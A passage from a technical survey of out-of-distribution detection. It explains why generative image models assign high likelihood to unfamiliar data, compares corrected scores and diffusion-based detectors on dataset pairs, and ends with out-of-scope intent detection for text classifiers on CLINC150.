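Entropy explains why the reversal disappears when the two datasets are swapped, and why blank images receive the highest likelihoods. But lower entropy doesn't always lead to a higher likelihood, because a large divergence can outweigh it. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) trained a flow on FashionMNIST and obtained an AUROC of 88% for MNIST, even though handwritten digits are simpler than pictures of clothing.

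### Smaller variance around the same mean

In their 2018 paper, Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the log-likelihood by a quadratic function around a point x₀. If the familiar distribution P and the unfamiliar distribution Q both have x₀ as their mean, the average difference is

E_Q[log p(x)] − E_P[log p(x)] ≈ ½ tr[∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_Q − Σ_P)]

where Σ_Q and Σ_P are the covariances of the two datasets. The matrix ∇² log p(x₀) describes how the log-likelihood curves, and near a peak it curves downward. For a standard Gaussian in one dimension, it is simply −1. If the familiar data have a variance of 1 and the unfamiliar data 0.25, the formula gives ½ × (−1) × (0.25 − 1) = 0.375, so the unfamiliar data are more likely by 0.375 nats on average.

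For a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every picture, Nalisnick and colleagues reduced the difference between SVHN and CIFAR-10 to

(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / (2σ²)

The three numbers measure how much more CIFAR-10's pixels vary than SVHN's in each color channel, summed over the image. Each α depends on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the Gaussian that the flow maps to. Since the squares can't be negative, the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN with practically any weights. This fits the finding that neither early stopping nor averaging five models removed the reversal.

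Nalisnick and colleagues also tested the idea by moving pixel values toward middle gray, which lowers their variance. This raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN pictures, as the formula predicts. The formula also fits the ImageNet model's higher likelihoods for SVHN, since ImageNet has the highest variance of these datasets and SVHN the lowest.

The approximation is crude, as the paper acknowledges. It is accurate only near the mean, and it assumes the two datasets have equal means, although their average pixel values differ by up to 38 of 256 levels. It also ignores correlations between pixels, which seems to be its most serious omission. A Gaussian with independent pixels and CIFAR-10's variances would give SVHN a log-likelihood only about 0.13 bits per dimension higher than CIFAR-10's. Glow's gap was about eight times as large, so most of it probably comes from correlations between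 pixels.

### Predicting pixels from their neighbors

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, look for the cause in the flow's design. Neighboring pixels are usually similar, so a coupling layer can choose its scales and shifts well by learning local correlations, without learning anything about animals or vehicles. These correlations are much the same in all natural images.

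The volume term turns this into a high likelihood. If the neighbors predict a pixel to within half the usual error, the layer can double the scale for that pixel and still produce output of the usual size. Doubling the scale adds one bit to the log-likelihood, so a picture in which every pixel is twice as predictable would gain one bit per dimension, about the size of the observed gap. This also fits the finding that Glow's volume term gave SVHN its higher likelihood.

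Two neighboring pixels are enough to show the effect without a neural network. Suppose familiar pixels have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.98, and the model is the Gaussian with these values. Along the direction in which both pixels brighten together, the variance is 1.98. Along the direction in which they differ, it is only 0.02. Unfamiliar pixels have the same variance of 1 but a correlation of 0.995, so their variances along the two directions are 1.995 and 0.005. Half the squared Mahalanobis distance then averages

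- ½ (1.98/1.98 + 0.02/0.02) = 1 for familiar pixels
- ½ (1.995/1.98 + 0.005/0.02) ≈ 0.63 for unfamiliar ones

The smoother pixels are more likely by 0.37 nats per pair, although the variance of each pixel is unchanged. Nearly all of the advantage comes from the low-variance direction. Duarte and colleagues likewise point out that likelihood training in general is most sensitive to the directions with the least variance, which may contain little information about the overall structure of an image.

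### A prior with the wrong shape

A flow or VAE usually maps its data to a single Gaussian, called the prior, even when the data form separate groups such as trousers and sneakers. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, argue that a smooth invertible map can't split one connected region into two. Some density must therefore remain in the gap between the groups, where unfamiliar inputs may fall.

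They first trained small flows on two-dimensional points from two separate clusters, then scored new points from the gap between them. With a single Gaussian as the prior, the average log-likelihood was −3.25 for familiar points and −4.87 for points in the gap. With a two-cluster prior, the average for points in the gap fell to −40.11. This experiment shows that a flow with a single-Gaussian prior can place too much density between clusters, but the flow still rated familiar points as more likely on average.

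When Glow was trained on the trousers and sneakers of FashionMNIST, a two-part prior raised the average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits from 1,372 to 2,680, making the digits less likely than the clothing. The two parts had to be 100 standard deviations apart. When Kamoi and Kobayashi trained on sneakers alone with a single Gaussian prior, the digits still had a high likelihood, with a negative log-likelihood of 1,595. The training data then contained only one group of clothing, so there was little mismatch with the prior to explain the result. On selected clusters of CIFAR-10 images, the two-part prior had little effect on Glow's likelihoods for SVHN.

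### Experiments that separate the explanations

Coupling layers and priors cannot fully explain why generative models rate unfamiliar data as more likely, because PixelCNN has neither and does the same. Kim and Yoon's flow, which uses residual blocks instead of coupling layers, also shows the problem, with an AUROC of only 2.6% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, went further and replaced the neural network with a single Gaussian fitted to the pixels. They compared it with deep autoregressive models, using negative log-likelihood as the score. The AUROCs were:

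| Familiar / unfamiliar | Deep autoregressive model | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 16% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 88% | 77% |
| CelebA / SVHN | 15% | 3% |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 82% | 72% |
| Tiny ImageNet / CIFAR-10 | 28% | 11% |
| Tiny ImageNet / SVHN | 5% | 0% |

The Gaussian fails and works on the same pairs as the deep models, so the reversal can happen without a deep network. A model's design may still make it better or worse, and Kirichenko and colleagues reduced it by changing which pixels the coupling layers use to predict the others. Wang and colleagues suggest that the geometry of high-dimensional distributions explains the reversal better than a flaw in the models does. But a Gaussian fits photographs very badly, so their experiment can't rule out poor fit as the cause.

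In a second experiment relevant to variance and entropy, Kim and Yoon added Gaussian noise to SVHN images and scored them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA. They raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0.001 to 0.02, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The AUROC rose steadily from a very low value and approached 100% once the standard deviation exceeded about 0.01, which is less than three of 256 brightness levels.

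Noise this weak hardly changes the variance of the pixels. In the units of Nalisnick and colleagues' formula, it adds about 0.1 to SVHN's variance of 49.6 in the first color channel, where CIFAR-10's variance is 61.9. Their simplified formula, which strictly applies only to the constant-volume Glow, would therefore predict almost no change. But even weak noise can greatly reduce local smoothness. In the two-pixel example, noise with a variance of 0.02 increases each pixel's variance by only 2%, yet it raises the average for the unfamiliar pair from 0.63 to 1.13, above the familiar pair's 1.

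The result also fits the entropy explanation. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 has an entropy of 4.4 bits per dimension, and a picture with this noise added has at least that much. No model could average fewer than 4.4 bits on the noisy house numbers, while Glow averages about 3.5 on CIFAR-10 photographs, so the noisy house numbers must rank as less likely than the photographs. However, the noise probably increases the divergence too, and Kim and Yoon acknowledge that they can't control that term. The experiment shows that the house numbers wouldn't score so well without their smoothness, but not how much of the original gap was due to entropy.

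### Data with few directions of variation

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) uses intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which data vary locally, to connect simplicity with the typical-set idea. Pictures of a single color have 3,072 values each but vary in only three directions, the amounts of red, green and blue. A model can put a very high density around such a set and still give it almost no probability, because the set has almost no volume.

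A model in 100 dimensions could put nearly all of its probability on a standard Gaussian and the remaining billionth on a second Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 in ten directions and 0.1 in the other ninety. Only one sample in a billion would come from the second Gaussian, but a typical point of it would have 10⁹⁰ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁸¹ times the density of a typical point of the first.

This account agrees with the entropy-based one, since data confined to a thin region have low entropy. It adds a quantity that can be estimated around a single input, whereas entropy describes a whole dataset. Flows that place all their density on a lower-dimensional surface also provide some indirect support. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem report that such flows, trained on FashionMNIST, correctly gave MNIST a lower likelihood.

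### Would a perfect model make the same mistake?

Lily Zhang and colleagues (2021), not the Zhang group that trained the PixelCNN above, argue that the cause is an error in the models. According to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, Lily Zhang's group objects that the typical-set account lets unfamiliar data overlap with the familiar distribution. If no house number could appear in CIFAR-10, a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero. The divergence of the house-number distribution from the model's would then be infinite, and no difference in entropy could make up for it. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem therefore accept that poor fit may be part of the problem.

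The explanations really conflict only on whether a perfect model can show the reversal. Under the typical-set and entropy accounts it can, but only if the two distributions overlap. For photographs of animals and vehicles against close-ups of house numbers, it seems more plausible to me that the distributions don't overlap, but even then a very small model error is enough to produce the reversal.

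A perfect model of CIFAR-10 could be mixed with the Glow trained on SVHN, with Glow given a weight of only 10⁻³⁰⁷. This weight would add about 1,020 bits, or 0.33 bits per dimension, to Glow's code length for each house number. The mixture would therefore encode house numbers in at most 2.057 + 0.33 = 2.39 bits per dimension, the same as the real CIFAR-10 model. In practice it would never generate a house number, and its likelihood on photographs would be indistinguishable from a perfect model's. If the entropy of CIFAR-10 is above 2.39 bits per dimension, the reversal would persist through almost any improvement in fit, whereas better models could eventually remove it if the entropy is lower. Synthetic pictures with a known density would allow a cleaner test, because an experimenter could compare the true likelihoods with the fitted ones.

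Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a different problem. Density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data, so even a perfect model can rank the same inputs differently when the coordinates change. Suppose a familiar quantity x lies between 0 and 1 and has the density 2x. The value 0.9 then has a density of 1.8, and 0.2 has a density of 0.4. Recording v = x³ instead loses no information, but the change-of-variables formula divides the density by 3x², giving 2/(3x). The same two inputs now have densities of 0.74 and 3.33. A detector that rejects low densities would therefore reject x = 0.2 first if the data were recorded as x, but x = 0.9 first if they were recorded as v.

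This is a strong objection to treating density as a natural measure of familiarity, but it doesn't explain the reversal for PixelCNN. That model assigns probabilities to discrete images, so relabeling the images changes neither their probabilities nor their order. PixelCNN still gives images of house numbers higher probabilities than familiar ones.

Lily Zhang and colleagues also prove that no detector can beat chance on every possible unfamiliar distribution. For any detector, let the unfamiliar distribution be the half of the familiar inputs that it scores as most familiar. This differs from the full familiar distribution, but the detector's AUROC on it is only 25%. The example is contrived, but it shows that every detector relies on some assumption about unfamiliar inputs. For a plain likelihood score, the assumption is that they are less predictable, pixel by pixel, than the training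 data.

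## Correcting the likelihood score

Several corrections keep the trained generative model but compute a different score from it. Swapping the familiar and unfamiliar datasets is a good test of these corrections. Plain likelihood fails when CIFAR-10 is familiar and SVHN is unfamiliar, but it works well the other way round. A correction that simply favored complex images would fix the first case but make the second worse.

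### Subtracting what images have in common

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train a second model, p_b, on randomly perturbed copies of the familiar data. The score is

−log p(x) + log p_b(x)

The perturbation should destroy the distinctive content of the data but leave background statistics intact. If both models give the background the same likelihood, it cancels in the ratio, and only the content affects the score. Ren, Liu and colleagues also applied this method to bacterial DNA, where the share of G and C can strongly affect a sequence's likelihood without identifying the species. A ratio of densities also avoids Le Lan and Dinh's objection about coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor.

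According to Zhang and colleagues, the likelihood ratio's original AUROCs were 91.2% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 99.7% for FashionMNIST against MNIST. Kim and Yoon built their own version with a residual flow and a 20% chance of perturbing each pixel, and measured 85.1% and 97.2%. But with MNIST as the familiar data and FashionMNIST as the unfamiliar data, the ratio scored 8.7%, while the plain likelihood scored 97.9%. Another perturbation rate might work better, but developers would need unfamiliar images to test it.

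Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2020), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, use an ordinary lossless image compressor instead of a second model. If L(x) is the length of the compressed image in bits, the score is

−log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Suppose a model trained on textured photographs scores two images, with these invented code lengths:

| Image | Model | Compressor | Score |
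|---|---|---|---|
| Textured, familiar | 10,000 bits | 14,000 bits | −4,000 |
| Smooth, unfamiliar | 7,000 bits | 9,000 bits | −2,000 |

The smooth image has the higher likelihood, so a detector that uses likelihood alone would accept it first. But the model uses 4,000 fewer bits than the compressor on the textured image and only 2,000 fewer on the smooth one. The smooth image is therefore more unfamiliar under the corrected score.

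Real code lengths show why this works for SVHN but not for CelebA. Zhang and colleagues report average bits per dimension for their PixelCNN and for FLIF, a lossless compressor. Subtracting FLIF's average from PixelCNN's gives −1.07 for CIFAR-10, −0.80 for SVHN and −1.11 for CelebA. SVHN now ranks as less familiar than CIFAR-10, but CelebA ranks as slightly more familiar. This agrees with Serrà and colleagues' results for PixelCNN with FLIF, which were 92.9% on SVHN and 53.5% on CelebA.

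The correction assumes that unfamiliar images with high likelihoods are simpler than the familiar ones. In one test with synthetic images, Wang and colleagues found that the compressor rated the unfamiliar images as slightly more complex. With a deep autoregressive model, the corrected score could not separate the two groups. The corrected score was also only 39% for Tiny ImageNet against CIFAR-10.

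The choice of compressor also affects the results. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, published results with Glow were 95.0% using FLIF but 75.4% using PNG. Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues (2020) obtained 93.9% by replacing the compressor with a Glow trained on a large collection of general images, though this requires the extra data.

Zhang and colleagues subtract local structure more directly. They train a second autoregressive model that predicts each pixel from only the 24 earlier pixels within three rows and columns of it. The score is the full model's code length minus the local model's:

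| Images | Full model | Local model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 3.12 | 3.25 | −0.13 |
| SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0.00 |
| CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 | −0.02 |

The full model, which uses the whole image, needs about 400 fewer bits than a model limited to a local window to encode a typical CIFAR-10 image, but there is almost no reduction for an image of a house number. The features it learned beyond the local window evidently don't help it predict house numbers.

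The AUROC rose from 11.3% to 96.9% on SVHN and from 60.2% to 94.9% on CelebA. With FashionMNIST as the familiar data, it reached 100% on MNIST. These are excellent results for models trained only on familiar images, but Zhang and colleagues tested no reversed pairs. They also left out CIFAR-100 because some of its classes overlap with CIFAR-10's. The size of the local window also needs care, because a window that covered the whole image would make the two models identical.

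### Checking whether the likelihood is typical

The typicality test treats unusually high likelihoods as suspicious, not just low ones. For a batch of M images, Nalisnick and colleagues compute

| (1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − H |

where H is the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. To set the threshold, they draw 50 random batches of the same size from held-out familiar images, compute this difference for each, and take the 99th percentile. They also tried estimating H from the model's own samples. With a Glow trained on FashionMNIST, that version detected no batches of 25 NotMNIST letters, while the version using training images detected them all.

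Larger batches help because the average of M likelihoods varies less than a single one. Suppose likelihoods are normally distributed, and those of unfamiliar images are shifted by 1.5 standard deviations. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test would detect 14% of single unfamiliar images, 32% of pairs and 98% of batches of ten. Nalisnick and colleagues' detection rates for Glow show the same effect:

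| Trained on | Unfamiliar | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The test wrongly flagged at most 2% of familiar batches in these experiments. It works with either CIFAR-10 or SVHN as the familiar dataset and the other as the unfamiliar one, and the builder needs no unfamiliar images to set it up. But all the images in a batch have to come from the same source. A single unfamiliar image among nine familiar ones would shift the average by only a tenth as much as ten unfamiliar images would.

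The test performs poorly on some dataset pairs even with large batches. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, it detected only about 20% of batches of 150 CIFAR-100 images. It also fails for the Glow model trained on CelebA, because the model's likelihoods for faces and CIFAR images overlap almost completely.

Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to single images, scoring each by how far its likelihood was from the median for familiar images. With deep autoregressive models, the AUROC rose from 16% to 69% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and from 5% to 93% for Tiny ImageNet against SVHN. But it fell from 88% to 77% for CIFAR-10 against CelebA. Many faces have low likelihoods, which the plain likelihood score already detects, while the distance score also penalizes familiar images with unusually high likelihoods.

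Density of states estimation, which Morningstar, Ham and colleagues introduced in 2021, extends the typicality test to several statistics. It computes statistics such as the log-likelihood for every training image, collects each image's values in a vector T(x), and fits a simple density q to these vectors. The score of a new image is −log q(T(x)), so any rare combination of values counts as unfamiliar. *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports averages over twelve dataset pairs of 69.3% for density of states and 70.1% for the typicality test. Both fell below 50% for CIFAR-10 against CelebA.

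Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024) fit a mixture of three Gaussians to two such statistics, the likelihood of the flow's code under its Gaussian prior and the image's compressed length. The fitted density describes how the two numbers normally occur together, so it avoids a weakness of plain subtraction. In Kim and Yoon's tests, subtracting the compressed length scored 34.1% for MNIST against FashionMNIST, while the mixture scored 99.2%. But the mixture scored 40.5% for CIFAR-10 against CelebA.

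Wang and colleagues also propose a test that needs no likelihood. An autoregressive model predicts each pixel value from the earlier ones, and the test checks whether the remaining errors are correlated. For familiar images, a good model should leave errors that look like white noise, meaning that they are uncorrelated and equally variable. The score is

d · Σ ρ_l²

where d is the number of values and ρ_l is the correlation between errors l positions apart. Each term averages about 1 for white noise. For a CIFAR-sized image, a correlation of just 0.1 at one of these distances would contribute about 31.

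Even a linear model works well with this test, reaching 95% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 92% for Tiny ImageNet against CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues take this as a warning about the benchmarks, since a linear model can't recognize a horse or a house number. When they compared CIFAR-10 with only the CIFAR-100 classes that don't overlap with it, the linear model's score fell to 60%. Applying the linear model to a VAE's reconstruction errors raised this to 80–84%.

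### Disagreement, refitting and dimension

Choi and colleagues train several generative models and penalize inputs on which they disagree. Their score is based on the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC):

−mean of log pᵢ(x) + variance of log pᵢ(x)

Models trained separately should agree about familiar images, because they were all fitted to them, but may disagree about others. Choi and colleagues used this disagreement to correct the likelihood score and reported an AUROC of 100% for distinguishing SVHN from CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues could not replicate this result with five Glow models. Their scores for SVHN either overlapped with those for CIFAR-10 or ranked SVHN as more familiar, and changing the optimizer or stopping training early made no difference. Shoushtari and colleagues measured an AUROC of 76.0% on the same two datasets.

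By a rough calculation, slight differences in training could decide whether WAIC works, which may explain why the result is so fragile. Glow's likelihood gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 is about 3,300 bits, or 2,290 nats. If the models agree closely on CIFAR-10, their variance on SVHN must exceed 2,290 to close this gap. That is a standard deviation of 48 nats, or only about 0.02 bits per dimension. The score also depends on the unit, because changing from nats to bits multiplies the mean by 1.44 but the variance by 2.08, which can change which of two inputs scores higher.

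Likelihood regret, from Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), applies to variational autoencoders. It measures how much the likelihood bound improves when the encoder is refitted to a single new input:

max over φ′ of B(x; φ′) − B(x; φ)

Here B is the lower bound on the log-likelihood, φ is the trained encoder, and φ′ is the encoder after refitting, which leaves the decoder unchanged. The trained encoder should already be close to optimal for familiar images, so refitting should raise their bound only slightly. For example, refitting might raise the bound from −1,500 to −1,490 for a familiar image and from −900 to −840 for a smooth unfamiliar one. The smooth image has the higher bound both before and after refitting, but its regret is 60, compared with 10 for the familiar image.

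Likelihood regret requires a separate optimization run for each new input. It also relies on the encoder fitting unfamiliar images poorly, so an encoder that generalized well would make it less effective. Neither Kim and Yoon nor Shoushtari and colleagues include likelihood regret in their comparisons.

Kamkari and colleagues' geometric account suggests another correction, which combines likelihood with local intrinsic dimension. The detector accepts an input only if both numbers are high enough:

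log p(x) ≥ a and dimension(x) ≥ b

A blank frame passes the likelihood threshold but fails the dimension one, while random noise does the reverse. Familiar data are enough to set both thresholds. However, an unfamiliar photograph with about the same likelihood and complexity as the familiar ones would pass both. The dimension is also an estimate that depends on how small a variation must be before the detector ignores it.

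### Scores from diffusion models

Most recent diffusion-based detectors score a new image by adding noise to it and examining how the model removes that noise, rather than by computing a likelihood. DDPM-OOD compares the restored image with the original. LMD masks part of the image and checks how well the model fills it in. DiffPath tracks the model's noise predictions across noise levels.

EigenScore measures how uncertain the model is about the original image after seeing only a noisy version. If D is the denoiser and the noise has standard deviation σ, the covariance of the possible originals is

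Cov(x | noisy x) = σ² ∇D(noisy x)

where ∇D describes how the output changes with each input value. The score sums the largest eigenvalues of this covariance, usually one to three of them, at several noise levels. To avoid computing the full matrix, Shoushtari and colleagues shift the noisy image slightly in opposite directions and compare the two outputs. They then standardize the result at each noise level using the training images.

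Suppose familiar values in one dimension are always −3 or 3, equally often, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. If the noisy value is 3, the original was almost certainly 3, and the variance of the original given the noisy value is 0.39. If the noisy value is 0, both originals are equally likely, and the variance is 9. An input from the gap between the groups therefore tends to get a high score. But a noisy value of 10 leaves practically no uncertainty, because 3 is by far the more likely original, so a very unfamiliar input can still get a low score.

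Shoushtari and colleagues argue that uncertainty is systematically higher for unfamiliar images. Their proof shows that a denoiser trained on one dataset makes larger errors on a second dataset than a denoiser trained on the second dataset does. But a detector uses one denoiser on both familiar and unfamiliar images, so the proof doesn't guarantee that uncertainty will be higher for the unfamiliar ones. For example, a smooth house number may be easy to restore even for a denoiser trained on photographs.

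The experiments are more encouraging:

| Familiar / unfamiliar | Diffusion likelihood | DDPM-OOD | DiffPath | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 54.5% | 94.4% | 72.9% | 82.5% |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 63.5% | 96.3% | 91.9% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 55.8% | 61.8% | 55.4% | 88.4% |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 48.0% | 46.2% | 47.5% | 65.2% |
| CelebA / SVHN | 75.3% | 99.2% | 96.4% | 89.6% |
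| SVHN / CelebA | 63.6% | 99.6% | 32.8% | 99.8% |
| Average of twelve pairs | 58.4% | 81.7% | 78.4% | 86.9% |

EigenScore stayed above 50% on all twelve pairs, including the reversed ones. Its largest advantage was on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. It did worse than DDPM-OOD whenever SVHN was the unfamiliar dataset, as one would expect if smooth images are easy to restore.

Some of this performance depends on tuning. Shoushtari and colleagues chose the number of noise levels and the averaging method on a validation set. In a separate experiment with fixed settings, the average was 83.4%, and the result for CIFAR-100 against CelebA fell from 70.0% to 44.8%.

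### Adding noise according to similarity

Kim and Yoon's 2026 method, SPEM, still uses a flow's likelihood but changes the image first. Their earlier experiment had shown that adding weak noise to SVHN images was enough to correct the order of the likelihoods. A real detector doesn't know which images are unfamiliar, so SPEM uses a pretrained ResNet-152 to decide how much noise to add:

1. Compute features for the training images, cap unusually large values, and store the results.
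2. For a new image, find the highest cosine similarity λ between its feature and a stored one.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.4 × (1 − λ) to the pixels.
4. Use the negative log-likelihood of the noisy image as the score.

An image with a similarity of 0.95 receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, and one with a similarity of 0.80 receives 0.08. The less similar image therefore loses more of its smoothness, which lowers its likelihood more.

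SPEM raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 2.6% to 99.2%. But the similarity λ alone reached 99.5% and matched or beat SPEM on nine of the ten pairs that Kim and Yoon tested. Apart from the capped values, λ is a nearest-neighbor score with k = 1.

A second version shows even more clearly how little the flow contributes. It discards the image and gives the flow only noise, with a standard deviation set by λ. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 99.4%. Kim and Yoon conclude that entropy, not image content, governs the likelihood. But this version could hardly have failed. The flow's only information about the image is λ, which it can recover almost exactly because 3,072 noise values are enough to estimate their standard deviation to within about 1%.

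To test whether the flow contributes anything, Kim and Yoon replaced λ with random numbers that separated familiar from unfamiliar images only moderately well. With SVHN as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, these numbers alone scored 75.9%, and SPEM using them scored 81.6%. The flow did contribute, but its plain likelihood had scored 99.7% on the same pair, so the added noise had evidently hidden most of what the flow could detect.

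### Reversed pairs and feature distances

The likelihood scores in Kim and Yoon's tests can be compared directly because they all use the same kind of flow. The typicality column is for single images, and the last column uses only λ.

| Familiar / unfamiliar | Plain likelihood | Compressor | Typicality | Background ratio | SPEM | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 2.6% | 79.4% | 88.7% | 85.1% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
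| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 99.1% | 99.4% | 96.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| CelebA / SVHN | 1.6% | 80.0% | 94.9% | 44.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| SVHN / CelebA | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 63.5% | 62.5% | 36.3% | 70.2% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 57.4% | 60.8% | 18.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 88.0% | 88.1% | 77.0% | 97.2% | 92.1% | 94.5% |
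| MNIST / FashionMNIST | 97.9% | 34.1% | 96.9% | 8.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Typicality is the most reliable of the three older corrections when the datasets are swapped, although it falls below chance for CIFAR-10 against CelebA. Subtracting a compressed length or a background model can make a working likelihood detector worse than chance. These results come from Kim and Yoon's own implementations, and results for the same correction vary a lot between studies. For CelebA against CIFAR-10, the compressor correction scored 57.4% in their tests but 99% with Wang and colleagues' autoregressive model.

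The corrections also differ in how much tuning they need. Typicality and the compressor correction need only familiar data. The background ratio requires choosing a perturbation rate, and the local ratio requires choosing a window size. For SPEM, Kim and Yoon used the same noise setting on every test pair, but they picked it from a range that worked well on those same pairs.

Feature similarity beats the three older corrections on every pair except FashionMNIST against MNIST, where the background ratio does better. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the ResNet-152 was trained on ImageNet's labeled photographs, while the flows were trained only on the familiar data. Still, the result is a good reason for a builder who has a suitable pretrained network to use it. Kim and Yoon didn't test the near pair of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On that pair, EigenScore reaches 88.4%, which is close to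 the 86.4% Barkley and colleagues got with a single Gaussian on the smallest frozen DINOv3, but well below the 97.0% they got with the largest.

Corrected likelihoods are therefore most useful for data that no pretrained network represents well, such as readings from an unusual sensor. If such data arrive in batches from a single source, the typicality test is a sensible first choice because it needs no unfamiliar examples and works much better with ten or more inputs. For single inputs, the ratio of a full model's likelihood to a local model's looks most promising, but it still needs testing on reversed pairs.

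## Flagging out-of-scope text sent to a classifier

Many assistants sort each request into one of a fixed list of intents, such as checking a balance or sending a text message, and then run the matching action. If a request fits no intent on the list, the classifier still picks one, and the assistant may do something the user didn't ask for. A detector that flags these requests lets the assistant ask a clarifying question or say that it can't help. The detector uses the same scores as for images, but the builder also has to turn a varying number of words into a single feature vector.

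The standard test is CLINC150, a collection of short requests covering 150 intents in ten domains, including banking and travel. It has 15,000 training requests, or 100 per intent. The test set contains 4,500 requests with known intents and 1,000 out-of-scope requests that match none of them.

### Choosing the encoder

Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, compared several encoders on CLINC150. BERT and RoBERTa are transformers pretrained to fill in hidden words, and RoBERTa's pretraining text was larger and more varied. After training on the known intents, the results were:

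| Encoder | Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Largest softmax probability | 91.5% | 43.9% |
| Convolutional network | Largest softmax probability | 94.1% | 24.4% |
| Convolutional network | Mahalanobis distance | 95.2% | 27.8% |
| BERT | Mahalanobis distance | 97.3% | 12.5% |
| RoBERTa | Largest softmax probability | 97.1% | 12.5% |
| RoBERTa | Mahalanobis distance | 98.4% | 7.3% |

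With RoBERTa and the Mahalanobis distance, a threshold that accepts 95% of the known requests would wrongly reject the other 225 and let through about 73 of the 1,000 out-of-scope ones. Using the same network's softmax probability instead would let through about 125. A likelihood ratio between two small language models, one trained on noisy copies of the requests, did much worse, with an AUROC of 91.4%.

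Some of the remaining errors are faults in the dataset. For example, CLINC150 labels one request for today's weather forecast as out of scope, although the dataset has a weather intent. Other errors involve requests that closely resemble supported ones. The assistant can send text messages but not read them aloud, and the detector accepted a request to read a friend's message. Podolskiy and colleagues consider such pairs of related actions the hardest problem for the method.

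### Why the relative distance helps before fine-tuning

Ren and colleagues tested BERT on CLINC150 before and after fine-tuning it on the known intents. The AUROCs were:

| BERT | Plain Mahalanobis distance | Relative distance | Largest softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 75.48% | 91.98% | – |
| Fine-tuned | 97.92% | 97.62% | 96.99% |

If the scores were normally distributed with the same spread for known and out-of-scope requests, 75.48% would mean the two groups' averages were about one standard deviation apart. Using the relative distance would double that gap, and fine-tuning would increase it to almost three standard deviations with either distance.

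A likely reason is that pretraining makes the encoder record much more than intent. "Balance please" and "Could you tell me how much money is in my savings account?" have the same intent but differ in length, politeness and wording. These properties vary in much the same way within every intent and among out-of-scope requests, so they add noise to the plain distance. The relative distance subtracts the distance to a Gaussian fitted to all the requests, which removes most of this shared variation. Ren and colleagues conjectured that fine-tuning makes the encoder emphasize intent instead, which leaves less noise to subtract.

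Measurements on another dataset support this explanation. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts on twenty topics. In the pretrained RoBERTa, the topic means were on average 1.5 degrees apart, while individual posts were 4.3 degrees from the mean of their own topic, so differences within a topic were larger than those between topics. After one pass of fine-tuning through the training data, the means were about 90 degrees apart and the posts about 20 degrees from their own mean.

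Podolskiy and colleagues found the same arrangement on CLINC150. Fine-tuning put the 150 intent means almost at right angles to one another, with known requests close to their own mean. Known requests then varied little along most of the remaining directions, where out-of-scope requests stood out. This pattern, which Kamoi and Kobayashi also found in an image classifier, explains why ordinary Euclidean distance did much worse. The directions that separate the intents must also help detect out-of-scope requests, because the relative distance largely cancels the other directions and still reached 97.62% with the fine-tuned BERT.

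### New topics and new styles

An assistant can meet unfamiliar text in two quite different ways. A request to book a haircut may be a new topic, while "yo how much cash i got" is a new style for a known one. Uppaal and colleagues tested both kinds of change, comparing a frozen RoBERTa with one fine-tuned for ten epochs:

| Familiar / unfamiliar | What changes | Mahalanobis, frozen | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbor, frozen | Nearest neighbor, fine-tuned |
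|---|---|---|---|---|---|
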